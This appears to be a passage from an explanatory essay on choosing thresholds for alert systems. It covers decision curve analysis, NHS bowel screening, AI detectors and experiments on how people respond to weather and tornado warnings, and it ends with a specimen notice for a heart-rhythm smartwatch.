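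A committee that measures harms and benefits can count those patients too. It can estimate deaths, complications and delays at each threshold, and the calculation automatically accounts for prevalence. But these outcomes are hard to compare. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* notes that the gain from a correct alert and the loss from a false one are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. Quality-of-life scores provide a common unit, but researchers usually derive them by asking people how bad different states of health are, so the comparison still depends on preferences. The results also depend on uncertain assumptions, such as how long distress lasts after a false positive mammogram.

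Asking people how bad an outcome is seems safer than asking how many errors they would accept. A patient can judge how bad a painful biopsy would be without knowing how common cancer is, and a researcher can account for that when calculating the threshold. This works less well for a loss of privacy or a false accusation, because there is no established scale for how bad these are.

Others would set the threshold by how people respond. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) describes a system that uses sound to warn drivers of hazards that cameras cannot see. Its designers set a limit on false alarms that people can tolerate, then maximise the number of correct warnings within it. In their test, allowing false alarms on even 1% of the short stretches of sound that the system checks produced 58 false alarms per hour of safe driving, and allowing 5% produced 262. The recordings contained only about six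 minutes of safe driving, so the lower figure is based on six alarms, but even a much lower rate would annoy most drivers.

The right limit depends on why people stop responding. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge who receives risk predictions from an algorithm. In one version, the judge responds less as the share of high-risk predictions rises, even if they are all correct. In another, the judge responds less as the share of errors rises. A more accurate algorithm would lead the second judge to respond more, but the first would do so only if the algorithm also flagged fewer people.

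Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) argue in *The Value of AI Advice* that designers should judge an AI adviser by how much it improves an expert's final decisions, weighed against the time the expert spends on its advice. The adviser should withhold advice that is unlikely to justify that time, and a less accurate model may be more useful if it performs well on the cases the expert finds difficult.

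The objection to this approach is that a limit on false alarms doesn't account for how bad a miss would be. Drivers might tolerate one false alarm a week from both a parking sensor and a system that detects children in the road, but it would be odd to give both systems the same limit. Observing how people respond to alarms can show what a threshold will achieve, but not how much each outcome matters. A designer who knows both can compare thresholds by their results, which seems better than relying on stated preferences or compliance alone.

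### Making the weight explicit

Vickers and Elkin introduced a way to make such comparisons in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). It uses the weight to convert false alarms into the same unit as correct detections:

net benefit = (correct alerts ÷ n) − (false alarms ÷ n) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Here n is the number of cases and t is the probability above which a person would want an alert. If t is 1 ÷ (1 + R), the last factor equals 1 ÷ R, so ten false alarms cancel out one detection for someone with a weight of 10. The next table gives the invented detector's net benefit per 10,000 cases, calculated from unrounded values.

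| Detector setting | Judged with a weight of 1 | Judged with a weight of 10 | Judged with a weight of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set for a weight of 1 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| Set for a weight of 10 | −114 | 28 | 43 |
| Set for a weight of 100 | −1,499 | −74 | 68 |
| Alert in every case | −9,800 | −890 | 1 |

A net benefit of 28 is as good as finding 28 dangers with no false alarms, and having no detector scores 0. Someone with a weight of 10 would therefore be better off with no detector than with one set for a weight of 100. Overstating this person's weight tenfold does much more damage than understating it tenfold, which is a reason for caution about the highest survey figures.

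These scores again assume that everyone acts on alerts. Suppose instead, as in the earlier illustration, that 90% of people act on them at the setting for a weight of 10 and 40% at the setting for a weight of 100. Even someone with a weight of 100 should then prefer the less sensitive setting, which would score 38, compared with 27 for the more sensitive one.

Vickers and colleagues warn that researchers often misuse the method by recommending whichever threshold makes their model look best. They should first decide which thresholds are reasonable, then check whether the model beats the alternatives across that range. Vickers and colleagues think it unreasonable to require a risk above 20% before doing a prostate biopsy, and they consider a threshold below 2% or 3% a stretch. A 20% threshold implies that a missed cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, and a threshold of 2%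 or 3% implies that it is roughly 30 to 50 times as bad.

If one test has the highest net benefit over the whole range of plausible weights, doctors can adopt it without knowing each patient's exact weight. That makes imprecise surveys more useful, since they only need to establish the range. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* evaluates an AI tool that classifies breast cell samples. Its main results cover thresholds from 5% to 30%, so readers can see how the tool performs whether they consider a missed cancer 19 times or 2.3 times as bad as an unnecessary referral.

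### Making false alarms cheaper

How much weight a false alarm deserves depends on what the alert leads to. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) suggests that a newsroom or a fraud team might accept many false positives from a detector of AI-made images, while a service that judges whether an artwork is authentic may need very few, because a false positive labels a human artist's work as synthetic. The same software could reasonably have a different threshold in each setting.

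Designers can use this by adding a second check before an alert has serious consequences. Suppose the invented detector is set for a weight of 100, and a reviewer then dismisses 90% of the false alarms but also, wrongly, 5% of the correct alerts. About 80 correct alerts and 158 false ones remain. The setting for a weight of 10 produces as many false alarms but finds only 44 dangers. However, somebody has to review 1,667 alerts.

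Second checks may work less well in practice because real and false cases are hard to separate. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026) tested a language model that reviews alerts from a security scanner. The scanner grouped several web requests into one alert, so some alerts contained both real and false cases. When the model accepted or dismissed whole alerts, it could remove at most nine of the 21 false positives without losing too many real cases.

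In *Tri-Reader* (2026), an AI pipeline for lung scans, one stage estimates which nodules are likely to be cancer. The researchers set its threshold low enough to keep 397 of 417 cancers. At that threshold, it removed about 420 harmless nodules but let 725 through. If nobody looked at the discarded nodules again, the filter would avoid about 21 false alarms for each cancer it missed. Anyone who would accept more false alarms than that to avoid one miss would be better off without the filter.

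Limited staffing can change which threshold and which detector work best. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) simulated alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in a hospital that could not follow up every request for help. At low and moderate capacity, one algorithm found an average of 13% more cases than another with a better overall accuracy score, because the first was more sensitive at the high thresholds the hospital had to use.

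### Published choices

NHS England's *NHS to detect and prevent thousands more bowel cancers* (2026) announced in January that the bowel screening programme would change its threshold to reduce misses. The home test measures blood in a stool sample, and in February the programme began lowering the amount that leads to further tests from 120 to 80 micrograms per gram. The health service expects to find about 600 more cancers early each year, an increase of around 11%, and 2,000 more people with high-risk polyps. About 3 in 100 participants will need further tests, up from 2 in 100. NHS England's stated reasons are that earlier treatment saves lives and can be less intensive, and that the change should save £32 million a year.

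The programme will offer 35% more colonoscopies to find 11% more cancers, so the extra colonoscopies will find cancer about a third as often as the existing ones. But many of them will find polyps worth removing, so not all are false alarms. According to the UK National Screening Committee's *More sensitive bowel cancer screening test implemented* (2026), modelling commissioned by the government predicts 867 fewer bowel cancer deaths a year after 25 years at the new threshold.

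Neither announcement includes a weight for the two errors, the number of colonoscopies expected to find nothing, or a survey of what patients want. The choice seems to follow measured benefits most closely, within the limits of capacity. The committee recommended a more sensitive test in 2018, but the rollout will take until March 2028 so that centres can recruit staff. Cancer Research UK reports that the committee considers 20 micrograms the optimal threshold and wants programmes to move towards it as colonoscopy and pathology capacity allows.

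New Zealand uses the same test at a lower threshold for people with symptoms than for people in routine screening (New Zealand Government, *Home test will unlock lower bowel screening age*, 2026). This is consistent with using the same weight for both groups, because cancer is more common among people with symptoms, and so a given amount of blood in the sample means a higher probability of disease. For the invented detector with a weight of 10, raising the prevalence from 1% to 10% would lower the best score threshold enough to find 85% of dangers instead of 44%.

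Turnitin makes software that looks for AI-written text in student essays. The company's vice-president of AI, Josh Johnston, says in Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) that it accepts missing some AI writing to minimise unfounded accusations. Turnitin does not report scores below 20% and aims to keep false positives under 1%.

That limit does not determine what share of accusations are wrong. Mount Royal University's *Advisory* cites a calculation for a detector that flags 90% of AI-written papers and 1% of honest ones. The probability that a flagged paper is AI-written ranges from below 50% to above 95%, depending on how many students use AI. Someone who considers a false accusation ten times as bad as a miss (a weight of 0.1) should want that probability to be above 91%. On average, this detector's alerts meet that standard only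 if more than 10% of papers are AI-written, and a university usually does not know whether the share is that high.

OpenAI made the opposite choice for teenagers who may be at risk of harming themselves. In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), the company accepts that it will sometimes alert parents when there is no real danger, because it considers that better than staying silent. Trained staff review each case before anyone contacts a parent, which should keep some false alarms from reaching families.

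The company also favours caution when it estimates users' ages. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) puts teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom, and states that users get the under-18 version of ChatGPT when their age is uncertain. Adults placed there by mistake can restore full access by sending a selfie to an identity-checking service, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). This second check makes a false alarm less harmful, but it still burdens adults to protect teenagers, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that many users object to giving up more personal details to correct the company's mistake.

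## What to tell people about a system's errors

Users will encounter false alarms and misses whatever threshold a designer chooses, and what they know about these errors may affect how they respond. Most experiments on this question compare a plain weather warning with one that also gives the probability of danger. The results mostly favour giving the probability, at least when the stakes are small. There is much less evidence on whether it helps to describe a system's overall record of misses and false alarms.

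### Fewer false alarms or a stated probability

If false alarms make people ignore warnings, forecasters could issue fewer warnings or state how likely the danger is each time. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) compared these approaches in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*. LeClerc (2014) gives the detailed results in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*.

The researchers analysed the decisions of 354 students who managed a road maintenance company for 60 simulated winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, while leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so it was best to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. A computer aid recommended salting when the chance of freezing was above a threshold, which differed between groups. Some participants also saw the probability of freezing. A control group saw only the temperature forecast.

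| Aid's threshold | False alarms | Misses | Expected cost per night, advice only | Expected cost per night, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 29 | 2 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 18 | 6 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 8 | 11 | $1,042 | $997 |

At the 20% threshold, adding the probability to the advice saved $59 a night. Raising the threshold to 30% instead saved $16, which could easily be due to chance. Always following the 20% advice would have cost $920 a night, while the control group's decisions cost $1,084. Advice alone closed about a fifth of that gap, and advice with a probability closed more than half.

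Participants also followed the advice more closely when they saw the probability. Their trust rose from 2.4 to 2.8 on a six-point scale, but this increase was not clearly significant.

False alarms somewhat reduced compliance with the aid. Participants followed its advice less at the 10% threshold than at the 20% threshold, where it raised nine fewer false alarms. They also followed it less at the 40% threshold, perhaps because it missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights. These results cover advice to leave the roads unsalted as well as advice to salt them, so they do not measure compliance with alerts alone.

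Showing people probabilities did not improve every decision. In earlier versions of the task, salting was worthwhile once the chance of freezing reached about 17%. LeClerc found that when the chance was between 17% and 23%, participants who were shown the probability salted less often than those who were shown only a temperature. People may think a one-in-five chance is too small to act on, even when acting is the better choice.

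### Firm advice and stated probabilities

In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, Bolton and Katok (2018) tested whether people respond better to firm advice or to a probability. In each of 100 rounds, students could pay for protection or risk losing 100 tokens. In the version most like an ordinary alert system, protection cost 75 tokens and the chance of a loss averaged 50%, so protection was worth buying only when a forecast put the chance above 75%. Each group had 30 students.

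| Information in each round | Paid for protection when it was worthwhile | Went unprotected when protection was not worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 77% |
| Firm recommendation | 62% | 86% |
| Probability | 88% | 81% |
| Both | 82% | 83% |

Giving people the probability was much better at getting them to protect themselves, while giving them the recommendation was slightly better at keeping them from paying needlessly. Giving them both worked nearly as well as the better option in each case.

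When protection cost only 25 tokens, most students bought it by default, and giving them a probability was better than giving them a recommendation at persuading them to go without it. Probabilities seem to have helped people depart from their usual choice when there was good reason to, rather than simply making them more cautious.

Students became less willing to depart from that choice as they saw more forecasts turn out wrong. The effect was more than 50% stronger when they received only recommendations. Bolton and Katok call this a cry-wolf effect, but they counted unexpected losses as errors as well as false alarms. Recommendations to buy the 75-token protection were also right at least three-quarters of the time on average, far more often than American tornado warnings are.

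A second study, with 118 students at another university, tested whether an explanation could replace the probability. Some students read how the researchers had worked out the recommendation from the cost and the expected loss. The explanation made no clear difference to how often they chose well, but students were again much more likely to buy protection when it was worthwhile if they were also shown the probability.

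### Tornado warnings with probabilities and colours

In *Communicating Uncertainty Information in a Dynamic Decision Environment* (2022), Gulacsik, Joslyn and colleagues asked 489 students to decide whether and when to shelter from 40 simulated storms, each with a series of seven changing forecasts. Depending on their group, students saw the forecast as a percentage, a range of percentages, a colour, a colour with a range, or the "watch" and "warning" categories that American forecasters use. The true chance of a tornado hitting the participant's home was never above 40%.

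All the groups overestimated the highest risks (25% to 40%). The average error was about 18 percentage points with a percentage, 25 with a range, 34 with watches and warnings, and 42 with colours. Adding a range to the colour reduced the error to 34 points, still more than with the range alone.

Colours also led people to confuse likelihood with severity. The instructions explained that colours showed likelihood and that all the storms had similar wind speeds. Even so, participants who saw colours varied their ratings of expected damage more than any other group. Someone who makes this mistake might take a mild colour to mean a weak tornado, when it means a small chance of a dangerous one.

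Participants who saw a percentage made better decisions, on average, than those who saw colours or watches and warnings. They also trusted the forecast more than those who saw only colours, rating their trust at 50 out of 100 compared with 43. But they sheltered from 26% of storms, compared with 36% for colours and 37% for watches and warnings. Given the game's costs, much of the extra sheltering in the other two groups was unnecessary.

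The usual American tornado warning marks an area on a map. Joslyn, Savelli and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Color-Coded Probabilistic Tornado Warnings on Risk Perceptions and Responses*, point out that a plain boundary implies that the risk is equal everywhere inside it. Qin, Joslyn and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses*, compared this kind of warning with five formats that showed probabilities, two of them in colour. In both experiments, the probability formats improved understanding and trust, although colours again caused several misunderstandings.

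The effect of seeing probabilities on people's decisions depended on the warning threshold. When the warning boundary marked a 10% chance of a tornado, people who saw probabilities made fewer correct decisions at low probabilities and more at high ones, with no overall gain. When it marked a chance of about 30%, they made better decisions overall. In interviews, people who had experienced tornadoes said they would not shelter at a 10% chance but would look for more information and share it with others.

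### Graded alerts

A graded alert has several levels that show how likely the danger is. Designers can then keep a low threshold for the mildest level without asking people to respond the same way to every alert. A mild alert might prompt someone to check the news, and a strong one to take shelter.

McPherson, Thomas and Klockow (2015), in *SSWR Grant Final Report NA12OAR4590118*, tested a simple version on 5,564 people across the United States. Each person made 96 decisions as an airport manager, choosing whether to protect the airport or risk a loss of twice the cost of protection. Protection was worthwhile when the chance of a tornado was at least 50%. Half of the participants also read that there was a "high chance" or a "low chance" of a tornado, depending on whether the probability was above or below 50%.

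People who saw only a plain yes-or-no map could not tell likely tornadoes from unlikely ones. Adding the words "high chance" or "low chance" made a large difference. At one location far from the storm, 52% of people protected the airport after reading "high chance", compared with 24% after reading "low chance". Closer to the storm, the figures were 84% and 59%. Among people with plain maps, those who read the words also trusted the forecasts slightly more (6.3 out of 10, compared with 6.0).

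Words and numbers did not fully remove the effect of distance. When the map showed a 40% chance of a tornado, 45% of people protected an airport near the storm, but only 26% protected one farther away. McPherson and colleagues also found that cool colours may lead people to underestimate the danger, so colour can make the danger seem either greater or smaller than it is.

A grade is harder to interpret when it combines likelihood and severity, as the colours of British weather warnings do, because the same colour can mean that minor disruption is likely or that a disaster is possible but unlikely. Mu, Kaplan and Dankers, in *Decision Making With Risk-Based Weather Warnings*, gave 341 students either the colour alone, the colour with a table explaining it, or the table with the storm's exact position marked on it. More information usually helped and increased trust, but it did not always improve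 decisions.

These experiments show that people respond differently to different grades of alert, but not whether they keep responding to strong alerts after many mild ones have been false alarms. That continued response would be the main benefit of grading.

### Labels for a medical AI device

Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, studied what patients want to know before they use an alert system. They showed 340 American patients labels for an imaginary smartwatch that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to blood clots. Each patient compared 16 pairs of labels, choosing which device they would trust more and which they would be more likely to use.

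| Change to the label | Increase in the chance of being trusted (percentage points) | Increase in the chance of being chosen for use (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Adds regulatory approval | 19.3 | 13.3 |
| Gives high accuracy instead of low | 16.6 | 14.9 |
| Adds checks by a healthcare provider | 15.5 | 17.9 |
| Adds the benefit over usual care | 14.1 | 15.6 |
| Describes external instead of internal testing | 2.8 | 3.6 |

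Better accuracy figures clearly increased trust, while the kind of testing behind them hardly mattered. The researchers changed the accuracy for patients with the condition and for those without it together, so the results cannot show whether patients cared more about misses or false alarms. Every label gave accuracy figures, so the experiment did not test how disclosing them compares with leaving them out.

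The accuracy figures had less influence on patients who found health information hard to read. High accuracy raised the chance of choosing a device by 21 percentage points among patients with high health literacy and by 8 among the rest. About 84% of ratings described a label as easy to understand, but 27% described one as too mentally demanding. The patients in the study were also unusually well educated (more than three-quarters had a university degree), so a notice for the general public needs to be simpler than many of them would require.

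### A specimen notice

The notice below is for a similar watch. It uses the figures of the invented system in the first section: 90% sensitivity, 95% specificity and 1% prevalence.

> Of every 1,000 people who use this watch, 10 have atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to blood clots. The watch alerts 9 of them and misses 1. It also gives false alarms to 50 people who do not have the condition. About 15 in 100 people who get an alert have atrial fibrillation, so if you get one, it is worth contacting your doctor. Your doctor will review the alert, arrange a heart test if you need one, and tell you whether the alert was right. If you don't get an alert, you are unlikely to have atrial fibrillation, but the watch can miss it, so it is still worth contacting your doctor if you have symptoms that worry you.

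The second paragraph has the strongest support. It combines a probability with a recommendation, which worked well in the salting task and in Bolton and Katok's game. But the probability in those experiments changed with each forecast, and the notice gives an average for all alerts. That average would also be wrong for a group with a different prevalence. If the watch can estimate the probability for each person, it should show that figure with the alert.

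The evidence for giving both errors as counts out of the same 1,000 people is indirect. It comes mainly from the finding that many people neglect prevalence when they compare error rates. The weather experiments used percentages, so the preference for counts is a judgement.

Participants in Ugarov and colleagues' game often doubted all-clear results that had to be true, which suggests that people need help interpreting such results. None of the warning experiments tested whether a sentence explaining silence provides that help. The advice about symptoms is a precaution against relying too much on a silent watch.

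The notice mentions the doctor's review because Zhu and colleagues found that such a review made patients more willing to use the device. The promise to report whether the alert was right is based on judgement, but it should at least prevent a problem with tornado warnings, where people may never learn that a warning was false. The notice has no colour coding because colours caused misunderstandings in the tornado experiments.

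### The objection that honesty weakens the response

Someone who reads that 85 in 100 alerts are false may decide to ignore the next one. The experiments give this objection some support. People who saw percentages sheltered less often, and those who saw a low probability of freezing sometimes didn't salt the roads when they should have.

The usual reply is that people find out about false alarms anyway. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* makes this case for volcano warnings. It argues that compliance falls most when people take alerts as yes-or-no predictions that keep failing, and suggests presenting an alert as a sign of raised risk instead. Bolton and Katok's results fit this argument, since wrong forecasts did more damage when students had received only firm recommendations. Field studies differ on how much false alarms reduce the response to real tornado warnings,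 so the benefit of presenting alerts this way is less certain outside the laboratory.

Knowing that most alerts are false is also not a good reason to ignore them all. Anyone who considers a missed case more than six times as bad as a needless check should still respond to every alert from the watch in the notice. Hiding the false alarms would only lead everyone else to act against their own preferences.

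Few people will do that calculation, so the notice has to say that a 15% chance is worth checking. It could also say that an alert raises the chance from 1 in 100 to about 15 in 100. LeClerc cites evidence that such comparisons encourage precautions, but they can also make people too cautious. Asking for a small first step may be safer, since people who would not take shelter at a 10% chance of a tornado were still willing to look for more information.

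However, warning people about frequent false alarms will not remove the alarms' effects. Students in Dixon and colleagues' experiment knew in advance that their aid would give false alarms, yet they still responded slowly to its correct alerts.
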